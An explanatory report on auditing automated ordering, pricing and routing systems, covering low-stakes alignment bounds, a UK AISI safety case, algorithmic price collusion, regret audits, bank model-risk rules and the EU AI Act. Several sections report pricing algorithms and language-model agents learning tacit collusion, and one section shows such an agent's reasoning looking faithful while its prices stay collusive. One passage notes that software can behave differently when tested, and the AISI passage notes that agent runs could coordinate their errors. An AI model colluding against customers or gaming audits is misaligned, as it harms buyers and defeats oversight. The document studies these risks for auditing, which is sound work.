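Research on AI alignment has a version of the loss bound that includes retraining. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over long periods counts. If one decision can cost at most ρ, and the system makes k decisions before its makers can retrain it on the results, the most it can lose before retraining is ρ × k. In the earlier example, ρ is $5,000 and k is 600 (200 orders a week for three weeks), which again gives $3 million.

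Under this condition, continued training can correct errors that nobody foresaw. When the world changes, the system performs badly for a while, then adapts as its makers train it on the new results. Christiano measures total loss relative to a system that does what its makers intend, and aims for that loss to grow no faster than ρk√T over T decisions. Four times as many decisions would then cause only about twice the loss, so the average loss per decision would keep falling.

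This describes a tendency and can't be used to set a budget. If the loss were exactly ρk√T, the average loss per order would fall below $50 only after 3.6 billion orders. The proof also applies to a class of simple, well-behaved learning problems that excludes neural networks, although Christiano expects a similar result for them.

For a retailer, the most doubtful assumption is that training rewards the right thing. The policy that learned from recorded sales was retrained at every step, and each time it stocked less and left more demand unmet. Retraining it more often would have made it decline faster. The time between retrainings also matters. Alibaba aims to retrain DeepStock every month and a half. The system places orders every four or seven days for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, which adds up to at least six million orders between retrainings. Each order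 is small, but a shared error could affect a great many of them.

The alignment team at UK AISI has used the condition in a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The system is an AI agent that does research in an offline data center, and its operators reset everything about every 12 hours. The argument depends on how often the agent makes a harmful error, how many actions it takes before a reset, and how many harmful actions an unacceptable outcome would require. The team assumes each error does as much harm as possible.

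The same reasoning applies to orders. If 1% of orders are badly wrong and it takes 20 bad ones to cause serious trouble, the chance of reaching 20 within 600 independent orders is less than 1 in 100,000. But if there is instead a 1% chance of a fault that makes all 600 wrong at once, the chance of serious trouble is 1%. The team says its argument fails if a few errors can do great harm or if errors are coordinated. It resets the agent partly to prevent coordination, but warns that separate runs might still act together because they share the same underlying system. Copies of an ordering policy in 200 shops can all go wrong together without any intent to coordinate, because they have the same flaws.

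Christiano adds that low stakes don't make a system safe if people can't understand what it is doing. Things can get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks serious. A pricing system could mark down coats a little earlier each winter, staying within its limits and bringing good sales in the week of each markdown, until hardly anyone buys a coat at full price.

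## Finding harms that profit and service figures do not show

The tests described so far measure what the company wants, such as higher profit, fewer stockouts and faster deliveries. A system can pass all of them by moving costs to people whose losses the company doesn't record. An ordering policy can keep stock low by sending suppliers small, late orders, which leaves the suppliers holding the goods. A routing policy can cut the cost per parcel by scheduling nine hours of deliveries for drivers who are paid for eight. In Zalando's first experiment, blocking managers' discounts raised profit but also raised prices by 30%.

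A company can catch some of these harms by recording more in its live trials, such as the hours drivers actually work, the orders suppliers cancel and the prices customers pay. Harms that depend on rival companies are harder to see. If a new pricing system earns 3% more, the profit figure alone can't show whether the system has become better at predicting demand or has learned that its rivals will keep their prices high if it does the same.

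### How pricing systems can learn not to compete

Suppose two shops sell the same coat, which costs each of them $50, and each can charge $100 or $90.

| First shop's price | Rival's price | First shop's weekly sales | First shop's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 40 | $2,000 |
| $90 | $100 | 60 | $2,400 |
| $90 | $90 | 42 | $1,680 |
| $100 | $90 | 25 | $1,250 |

In any single week, the first shop earns more at $90 whatever the rival charges. The same is true for the rival, so competition should bring both prices down to $90. But suppose the rival's system responds to a cut by charging $90 for the next two weeks. The first shop gains $400 in the week of the cut and then loses $320 in each of the next two, so it ends up $240 worse off. A system that learns from its results will stop cutting its price. When companies keep prices high this way without an agreement, economists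 call it tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning systems would discover this by themselves. They simulated markets in which each company used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of the companies' last prices and its own next price. With two companies and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

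new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × best value available next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ is the weight it gives to the future, usually 0.95. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table. Because each entry includes the value of the next period, a price cut that triggers retaliation eventually gets a low value. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

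The researchers measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit if the companies set prices together like a monopolist. They averaged the gain over 1,000 simulated markets of each kind.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two companies | 85% |
| Three companies | 64% |
| Four companies | 56% |
| Two companies, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
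| Two companies that give little weight to the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row is a useful control. Punishment later can't deter a program that hardly values the future, and these programs priced almost competitively. (Even fully competitive programs could show a profit gain of close to 12%, because the 15 allowed prices don't include the exact competitive price and the programs may have to round up.)

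To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the programs took so long to settle down. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods, which is 97 years at one price an hour. They began raising prices much earlier, and a company could train its system in a simulation first. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes a critique by den Boer and colleagues, who argue that the simulations are not enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude.

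Systems can also keep prices high by mistake. Suppose two shops charge $100 and run identical software that tests new prices on the same days. Whenever one tries $90, so does the other, so neither learns how many customers it would win by undercutting its rival. Customers keep paying $100 even though neither shop punishes the other for cutting prices.

### German fuel stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. German fuel stations must disclose their prices, so pricing software can track every rival's prices and researchers have a detailed record. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it.

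The researchers therefore inferred adoption from each station's behavior. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its price responded to crude oil costs and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

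Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations anyway. For example, a station that expected more traffic might have bought the software and raised its margin for that reason. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. The results would still be misleading if a brand changed something else at the same time, such as its loyalty card.

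Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by about 15%, so a station that had earned 8 cents a liter would earn 9.2. The effect was much weaker for stations with no local competitor. Better forecasts should help those stations too, so the difference suggests that the software weakened competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted the software than where none had. Normann and colleagues note that when only one of two stations had adopted it, margins were similar to those under human pricing.

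In markets where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but it isn't proof of collusion. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively. They also couldn't tell whether neighboring stations used the same software.

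An audit of a single station would probably have reported a success, because the station's margin rose, its prices responded quickly to costs, and its accounts did not show what drivers were losing.

### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can keep prices high without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated part of a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4. One set of instructions again produced significantly higher prices and profits than another, although the effect was weaker than in the original. A company could therefore change how hard its agent competes just by rewording the agent's instructions.

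Telling the agents not to collude has had mixed results. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Simulated fines brought prices close to that level, and adding an active new competitor had the largest effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below what ordinary competition would produce. A company that copied the instruction could lose profit by pricing lower than competition requires, so it needs to test the wording on its own agent and measure the prices.

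The same study found that collusion weakened when the agents differed, for instance in how patient they were. Differences in model size did little to weaken it and could even make collusion easier, with the smaller model following the larger one's price. Reading the agents' written reasoning isn't enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and found that the one whose reasoning was most faithful on one measure still priced above the competitive level.

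### What happens when people keep control

Most companies have a person somewhere in the process, and Normann and colleagues tested what difference that makes. Their 300 participants acted as companies in two-company markets, with 100 in each of three groups. The first group set prices themselves. The second could hand all their decisions to an algorithm at the start of each game, and the third could get the algorithm's advice and override it. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper company and would pay no more than 4.

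The algorithm had already learned to collude. It charged 4 as long as both companies had charged 4 in the previous round. If either charged anything else, it charged 1 until both had charged 1, then went back to 4. When both companies charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A company that undercut the algorithm by charging 3 earned 180 in that round and 30 in the punishment round, an average of 105 over the two rounds.

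| Average market price | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available, compared with people only | +0.64 | −0.40 |
| Advice available, compared with people only | −0.43 | −0.90 |

Full delegation raised prices at first. By the fifth game, both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group without it. Across all five games, prices under full delegation did not differ significantly from those set by people alone.

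People lowered prices by responding badly to the algorithm. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one company had delegated, its human rival undercut it, waited out the punishment and undercut it again. The rival earned less than it would have by cooperating, but the delegating company did far worse, earning about 21 per round instead of about 90. The researchers think these players wanted to beat their opponent more than they wanted the money. In the advice group, people kept overriding the recommendations, which prolonged the punishments.

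Nobody was checking whether customers paid too much, so none of this was oversight in the usual sense. When both companies delegated fully, the price was always 4. A company that trained its managers to follow the software's recommendations might therefore remove the behavior that kept prices down.

In another experiment, people followed advice that favored sellers. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, had 129 participants, in groups of three, choose how much to produce over 25 rounds. Under competition, each would produce 24.75 units and the price would be 25.75. If they acted like a monopolist, each would produce 16.50 units and the price would be 50.50. Some participants received advice 8.25 units too low for a competitive market and weren't told it was. They produced less than the competitive amount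 and earned higher profits. An auditor therefore can't assume that human approval protects customers, and has to look at prices.

### The regret test

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that does not require the system's reasons or source code. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, if everyone else's prices had stayed the same. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation will miss many such opportunities, while a competing seller should miss few.

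The amount forgone is called calibrated regret, or swap regret:

regret = the largest possible value of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

T is the number of rounds, pₜ the price in round t, c the cost of one unit and xₜ(p) the sales in round t at price p. σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge $90 whenever you charged $100". The auditor looks for the rule that would have added the most profit.

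In each round, the seller must log the price it charged, what it sold, and the probability its system gave each possible price. The auditor needs the probabilities to estimate sales at the prices the seller didn't charge, using the same weighting as off-policy evaluation. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs, and uses the cost in that range that makes the seller look best.

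Suppose the coat shop's system charges $100 in 90% of weeks and $90 in the other 10%, chosen at random, while the rival always charges $100. Charging $90 instead would earn another $400 in each of the $100 weeks, so the regret is 0.9 × $400, or $360 a week. That is a large sum for a shop that makes about $2,000 a week, and the system would fail a strict test once there was enough data.

The comparison has to consider each price separately. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller can recognize customers who won't pay much. It offers them a low price and matches its rival's inflated price for everyone else. The seller would pass a test that only checked whether some single price would have earned it more, because none would have. Checking each price separately shows that it would have earned more by undercutting its rival whenever it charged the high price.

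A pass means that, for some plausible cost, the seller was responding almost as profitably as it could to the market it faced. If every seller passes, the market is close to what economists call a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller gains by departing from its own pattern of prices, but those prices may still be high.

The test's main weakness is that its result depends on the cost the auditor assumes. If the coats cost $70 instead of $50, the shop would earn $1,200 a week at either price and its regret would be zero. An auditor who accepts $70 as plausible will therefore pass a shop whose real cost is $50. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports the same problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers whose prices were above the competitive level. The sellers failed when the auditor knew their costs precisely and passed when the assumed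 range was too wide. A company auditing its own system can avoid this by using the cost in its accounts.

A company can't check its rivals in the same way, and one seller's pass is little evidence about the market as a whole. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can approach the monopoly level even if one seller uses an algorithm that meets the regret standard, as long as a second seller chooses a pricing policy that earns it a reasonable profit against that algorithm. The second seller can even draw its prices from fixed probabilities, without responding to the first seller, so neither threatens the other. Both gain, and neither has much reason to change. The second seller might fail the test, but the first seller's auditor would never see the second seller's data.

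Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either. The seller may be new to the market, or its system may be bad at setting prices. It may also have too little data, because the test adds a margin of error to the estimated regret before deciding whether the seller passes. With two possible prices, the rarer one charged 10% of the time, that margin falls to 5% of the highest price only after about two million rounds. With ten prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, it takes nearly seven billion. An online marketplace might reach two million rounds, but a shop that changes coat prices weekly will not. The 2025 version of the test no longer requires the seller to try every price. For untried prices, it assumes the highest regret that the data allows, so a cautious seller can pass if even that regret is low.

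### Testing how a policy responds to a rival

A company with too few sales for a regret test can experiment on a copy of its pricing policy. The auditor lowers the rival's price in the input data, records the prices the policy sets over the following weeks, and then repeats the test with an increase of the same size. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could run similar tests before a company starts using its software.

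Competitive shops also match price cuts, so matching alone is little evidence of collusion. The simulations by Calvano and colleagues showed a more suspicious pattern. When they forced one program to make a small cut, both programs then priced well below that level before gradually raising their prices again. Neither needed to go that low to keep its customers, but doing so makes sense as punishment for the first cut.

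Regulators who can test both companies' policies can also use the method in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026). It draws a map in which each point is a pair of prices, with an arrow to the pair the two policies would choose next. In a collusive market, many arrows lead to the stable high prices, often through a few gateway points that act as the punishment. Two measures of this structure were strongly correlated with how far profits exceeded the competitive level. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have so far tested the method on Q-learning programs, whose maps are small enough to draw in full.

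A commercial system may read hundreds of inputs, and nobody can test every combination. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that software can behave differently when it is being tested, so the auditor should compare test results with the prices the company charged after real price cuts by its rivals.

### Comparing what different customers pay

A system can pass the regret test and still treat some customers badly. Under the test, sellers may use any information they have, so a system can do better on it by charging more to people who have nowhere else to shop. To find this harm, auditors have to compare how the system treats different customers.

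An auditor can create pairs of test accounts that differ in one respect, such as a history of buying expensive clothes, and use both to look up the same coat at the same moment. Some pairs should be identical, because a company that tests prices at random will show different prices even to identical customers. Suppose that across 200 pairs the price is on average $4 higher for the account with the expensive history, and the standard deviation of the difference is $20. The standard error is then $20/√200, or about $1.40, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor should take the accounts as far as the checkout, since a system can show everybody the same price and then offer only some of them a coupon or free delivery.

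Test accounts show the effect of one detail, but real customers differ in many ways at once, so the auditor should also compare what different groups of customers paid. Prices can vary with customers' age or income even when the pricing system has no data on either, because a postal code or type of phone may carry much of the same information.

An auditor's choice of what to adjust for can hide a price gap. Suppose customers in towns without a rival shop pay an average of $92 for a coat that costs $86 elsewhere, and delivery to those towns costs $1 more. Adjusting for delivery leaves a gap of $5. If the auditor also adjusts for how sensitive each customer is to price, the gap may vanish, but only because the system used that sensitivity to decide whom to charge more. The company should adjust for the cost of serving customers and report the gap that remains. Whether a $5 gap is acceptable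 can't be settled by statistics, so someone with authority over prices has to decide, preferably before seeing which customers are paying it.

### Shared software and the law

American antitrust law has mainly targeted agreements between companies. Hartline and colleagues explain that, under the usual reading, tacit collusion alone is not illegal, partly because a court can hardly order a company to ignore its rivals when setting prices. Learning systems that reach high prices separately could therefore harm customers without breaking the law. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that reading the source code of such systems would reveal no intent to collude.

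Competing companies face more antitrust risk when they buy pricing software from the same vendor, because the vendor can pass information between them or coordinate their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The best-known case involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. The US Department of Justice sued in 2024, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents. In 2023, customers also sued Las Vegas hotel operators over shared pricing software.

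San Francisco went further in 2024 and banned automated rent-setting. Lawyers call this a per se rule, which makes a practice illegal whatever its effect. Under the alternative, the rule of reason, a court weighs the effects in each case. Hartline and colleagues think their regret test could serve as a per se rule, but that regulators would need the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible.

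A complete ban on pricing algorithms also removes any benefits they have. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarizes the case supporters make for them. There is some evidence that the algorithms make rents follow the market more closely, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also give cartel members more reason to undercut one another when they expect high demand.

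The legal risk from shared pricing software depends on facts that an auditor can establish without being able to explain the software's prices. The auditor should find out which competitors use the same product, whether the vendor trains it on their confidential data, whether the company's own data is used in recommendations to those competitors, and how often managers accept the recommended price. The company's lawyers can then check the answers against the current rules wherever it sells.

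## What evidence rules and auditors accept

A company can sometimes defend a decision without explaining it, depending on what it owes and to whom. Some rules let the company justify a decision by showing that the method used has a good record, while others require it to say what led to the decision.

### Justifying a decision by its record

A company can reasonably rely on a method if the method has done well in similar cases, conditions haven't changed and the company can afford the likely mistakes. It can check all three from its orders, sales and costs. By this argument, it can be right to order 1,400 umbrellas without knowing why the system chose that number.

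Doctors sometimes use treatments before anyone can explain how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it acts on the body. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than verifying it.

It is hard to decide which past decisions count as "similar". In the specimen calibration report, coverage was 84% overall but only about 65% in promotion weeks and among the orders furthest above the surrogate. An unusually large umbrella order in a promotion week belongs to all three groups, so the record looks acceptable or poor depending on which group the auditor picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If the auditor knew that rain drove the order, they could look at earlier rainy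 weeks. Without a reason, the cautious choice is the least favorable group that clearly includes the order and has enough cases to measure. A purchase unlike any before it, such as the 20,000 patio heaters, has no record of similar decisions to check.

### Do machines face a stricter standard?

Few retailers have asked their buyers for a full account of how they decided on an order. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A manager accepts "I expected rain" from a buyer without asking how the buyer's brain produced that expectation. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine's reasons should not have to go deeper than that.

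Human explanations are a weak benchmark, as the wrong answers in Polanyi's electric-shock example show. But treating the buyer and the system equally could also mean asking more of the buyer, for instance by scoring both sets of forecasts the same way.

There are also reasons to treat human and machine decisions differently, and *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a stricter standard for machines in some situations. A buyer's bad habit affects one category of goods, while a flawed model can misorder for 200 shops on the same morning. Managers know roughly how tired or overconfident people go wrong, but clinicians had little basis for predicting when the retina network would fail. A machine is also much easier to test, because an auditor can rerun its decisions.

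These differences justify demanding more testing of a machine, but they are a weaker argument for demanding fuller reasons, because a well-written reason would not stop 200 shops from failing together.

### When the company owes somebody a reason

Suppose a delivery company's system predicts which drivers will run late and gives them fewer routes. It flags 50 drivers and is right about 45 of them. That record may justify the policy on average, but five drivers lose work by mistake. One of them was late in March only because a depot kept opening late. She can correct the error only if somebody tells her the March deliveries counted against her.

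In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on people's interest in being able to advocate for themselves. The driver needs to know what to contest and what to change, and she can't learn either from an accuracy figure. She may also want to know whether the decision had a lawful basis, since a system can predict lateness well from information the company has no right to use.

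In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

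A company can produce that kind of explanation for a system it doesn't fully understand by rerunning the driver's case with two fewer late deliveries and checking whether she keeps her routes. The rerun has to use the model that made the decision, because a surrogate model might give a plausible answer that is false for this driver.

### How American bank supervisors test models

Banks have the longest experience of checking models under regulatory supervision. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2026), the guidance set detailed expectations for how banks develop, validate and govern models.

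The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are competent to find a model's flaws, independent enough to report them and influential enough to get the model changed. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the ordering system is not independent. An outside consultant may be independent and competent, but the challenge still fails if nobody has to respond to the consultant's report.

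To validate a model, reviewers assessed whether its design made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its output with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. SR 11-7 called for a variety of tests because each has weaknesses, and for early-warning measures when a model's results take a long time to arrive, as they do for winter coats. When a bank adjusted a model's forecasts, it was supposed to test both the original and the adjusted forecasts against outcomes, which is the comparison Zillow's overlays needed.

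On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The law firm Davis Polk calls its approach more principles-based.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
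| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how much rests on it |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigor matters more than the reviewers' place in the organization |
| Human overrides | Track them; if they are frequent or usually improve results, the model may need rebuilding | Not mentioned |
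| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces the text, retains effective challenge, outcomes analysis and the point that several models can fail together when they share data or assumptions. It also lets a bank use a model before validation in an urgent case, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

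The guidance leans toward justifying a model's decisions rather than explaining them, but a good record is not enough, and reviewers must still assess the model's design. Where a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, the guidance says that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. It also recommends outcomes analysis for models that rely heavily on expert judgment, so that human judgment is also checked against results. If a vendor withholds its code, the bank should still monitor the product and compare its output with results.

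SR 26-2 is not binding. It says "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a rule defining that phrase. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the rule as setting a higher bar.

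### The gap for generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps other AI models in scope. If a bank ran the umbrella shop, the guidance would cover a neural network that forecasts demand but not a language model that reads suppliers' emails and places orders. The guidance doesn't define "agentic", so it's unclear whether it would cover a neural network that sends its own orders to suppliers.

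The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many of their AI concerns themselves.

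On November 4, the OCC partly filled the gap on its own by issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. (The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence.) The framework classifies a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. SR 26-2 would generally exclude a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, but the OCC notes that under its framework such an agent may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

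*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. The framework treats explainability as one of several risk factors, along with whether the bank can reverse the decision. It also suggests monitoring for rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

Bank examiners are asking about AI anyway. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that regulators had begun to raise it in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that can't produce evidence will have difficulty in an examination even where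 no rule requires it to have any.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The bank guidance does not apply to retailers. The European Union's AI Act can apply to them, but its strictest requirements are for systems it classifies as high-risk, and that classification depends mostly on how a system affects people.

| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Orders umbrellas | No | Stock decisions are not on the Act's list |
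| Sets the price of coats | No | Shop prices are not on the list, though other laws apply |
| Sets an individual's price for life or health insurance | Yes | Listed |
| Judges whether a shopper is creditworthy enough to pay in installments | Yes | Listed |
| Chooses a warehouse, carrier or route | Usually no | It decides about goods and vehicles |
| Assigns deliveries using each driver's past behavior or personal traits, or rates drivers' performance | Yes | Listed under employment |
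| Acts as a safety component in managing road traffic | Yes | Listed under critical infrastructure |

A routing system can become high-risk without anyone intending it. If it assigns parcels by distance alone, it is probably outside the high-risk rules. If engineers add each driver's speed and record of late deliveries to improve the estimates, the system may allocate work by individual behavior. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Warehouse robots need a separate legal check because their status under the Act depends on product-safety law.

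These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports. Every "yes" in the table is a listed use, so the 2027 date applies.

### What the Act asks of human overseers

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can oversee them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Companies that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

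| What overseers should be able to do | What a reviewer can manage in practice |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Learn which data it reads and where it has done badly; leave small, persistent errors to a control chart |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Record a forecast before seeing the system's; awareness alone may change little |
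| Interpret its output correctly | Know that 1,400 is a 90th percentile and not a best guess, without knowing what produced it |
| Disregard or reverse its output | Override it, though only a comparison of results shows whether the overrides help |
| Stop it | Stop it safely if an older method is ready to take over |

Nothing in the left column requires the overseer to know the full reasons for a decision, so a company can comply while using a system whose patterns nobody can state. But when a listed system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, the Act separately entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't cover listed systems for critical infrastructure. The driver who lost her routes could be entitled to an explanation.

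Time is a more practical obstacle. A dispatcher who has an hour to approve 400 drivers' schedules has nine seconds for each. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene in practice. The dispatcher's job description may put them in the loop, but nine seconds isn't really enough time to judge a schedule. The company would do better to approve ordinary schedules automatically within limits and give the dispatcher 20 unusual or randomly chosen ones, with three minutes for each.

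### The audit file

SR 26-2 says that internal auditors should check whether the people who build or validate a model are rigorous and follow the company's policies, and that auditors generally shouldn't repeat that work themselves. To make this check, they need a file that the company fills in as it works.

The umbrella order might leave the following record.

| Record | Example | What it lets the auditor check |
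|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Monday, June 1, 2026, 6:02 a.m.: 1,400 umbrellas | Whether the log contains every order the company placed |
| Model version | Version 14, trained on data to January 31 | Whether the evidence concerns the model now in use |
| Inputs as known at the time | That morning's weather forecast and stock count | Whether a rerun gives the same order |
| Forecast | 90th percentile of demand: 1,400 | Coverage and accuracy |
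| Limits in force | At most 2,700 umbrellas an order | Whether the order complied, and who last changed the limit |
| Override | None; the buyer's own forecast, made first, was 900 | Who decided, and whether overrides save money |
| Outcome | 1,100 sold, 300 left over | The cost, and whether a stockout hid any demand |

The auditor should start by checking for entries missing from the log. If the company's payment records show 5,400 orders and the log shows 5,391, the other nine may be emergency purchases made outside the system, or they may be the year's worst orders, which someone left out or deleted. People whose mistakes the log could reveal should not be able to edit it. Otherwise, a purchasing team could wait for the sales figures and then change its forecasts to match.

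The auditor can draw 60 orders at random, rerun each one with the saved model and inputs, and check whether the result is the same. If all 60 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the orders would fail the check. The auditor may never be able to reproduce a language model's decision, because the model may give a different answer each time and its vendor may withdraw it. The company therefore has to save the full text it sent, the settings and the reply.

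A company also has to keep the file on a decision until the results are known. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. A shop that kept its logs for only six months would delete the records behind a winter coat order before it knew whether the order had made a profit.

### Wording the finding

With a complete file, an auditor can support a finding such as "The system performed within its limits from January 5 to July 12, 2026." Anyone can look up the limits, but the finding means little if they are too loose. A system with a cap of 14,000 umbrellas could waste thousands of dollars on an order without exceeding the cap, so the finding should state the limits and compare them with what the company can afford to lose. The company must also have set the limits before the period began.

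Managers often want a broader assurance than that. The findings on the right below use invented figures.

| Tempting finding | What the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| "The system reasons soundly" | "When we substituted a dry forecast, the order fell in 188 of 200 cases" |
| "The order for 1,400 umbrellas was right" | "Fifty orders of this kind cost an average of $90 less than the buyers' orders would have" |
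| "The system is safe" | "None of the 5,400 orders exceeded its limit, and extra spending stayed below $300,000 a week" |
| "People oversee the system effectively" | "Reviewers approved 490 of 500 flagged orders, taking a median of eight seconds" |
| "The system will continue to perform well" | "This finding lapses if the model, its data feeds or the product range changes" |

An audit file can't establish that a system "reasons soundly", because different reasoning can produce the same file. One system might order extra umbrellas because it has found a lasting link between match days and rain. Another might rely on a supplier code that happened to accompany the last six rushes. If they placed the same orders, their logs, costs and coverage would match until the supplier changed its codes. Reruns could reveal that the second system depends on the code, and the auditor should report that, but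 they wouldn't establish that everything else the system relies on is sound.

Auditors traditionally include four things in a finding: the standard that applied, what happened, its cause and its effect. For a learned system, the cause may stay unknown. If stock ordered for promotions sold out 35% of the time and the company had accepted only 10%, the auditor can report the shortfall and its cost, write "cause not established" and recommend a lower limit on the system's authority during promotions. This is better than copying the cause from the explanation on the system's printout, because a later reader would assume the auditor had confirmed it.
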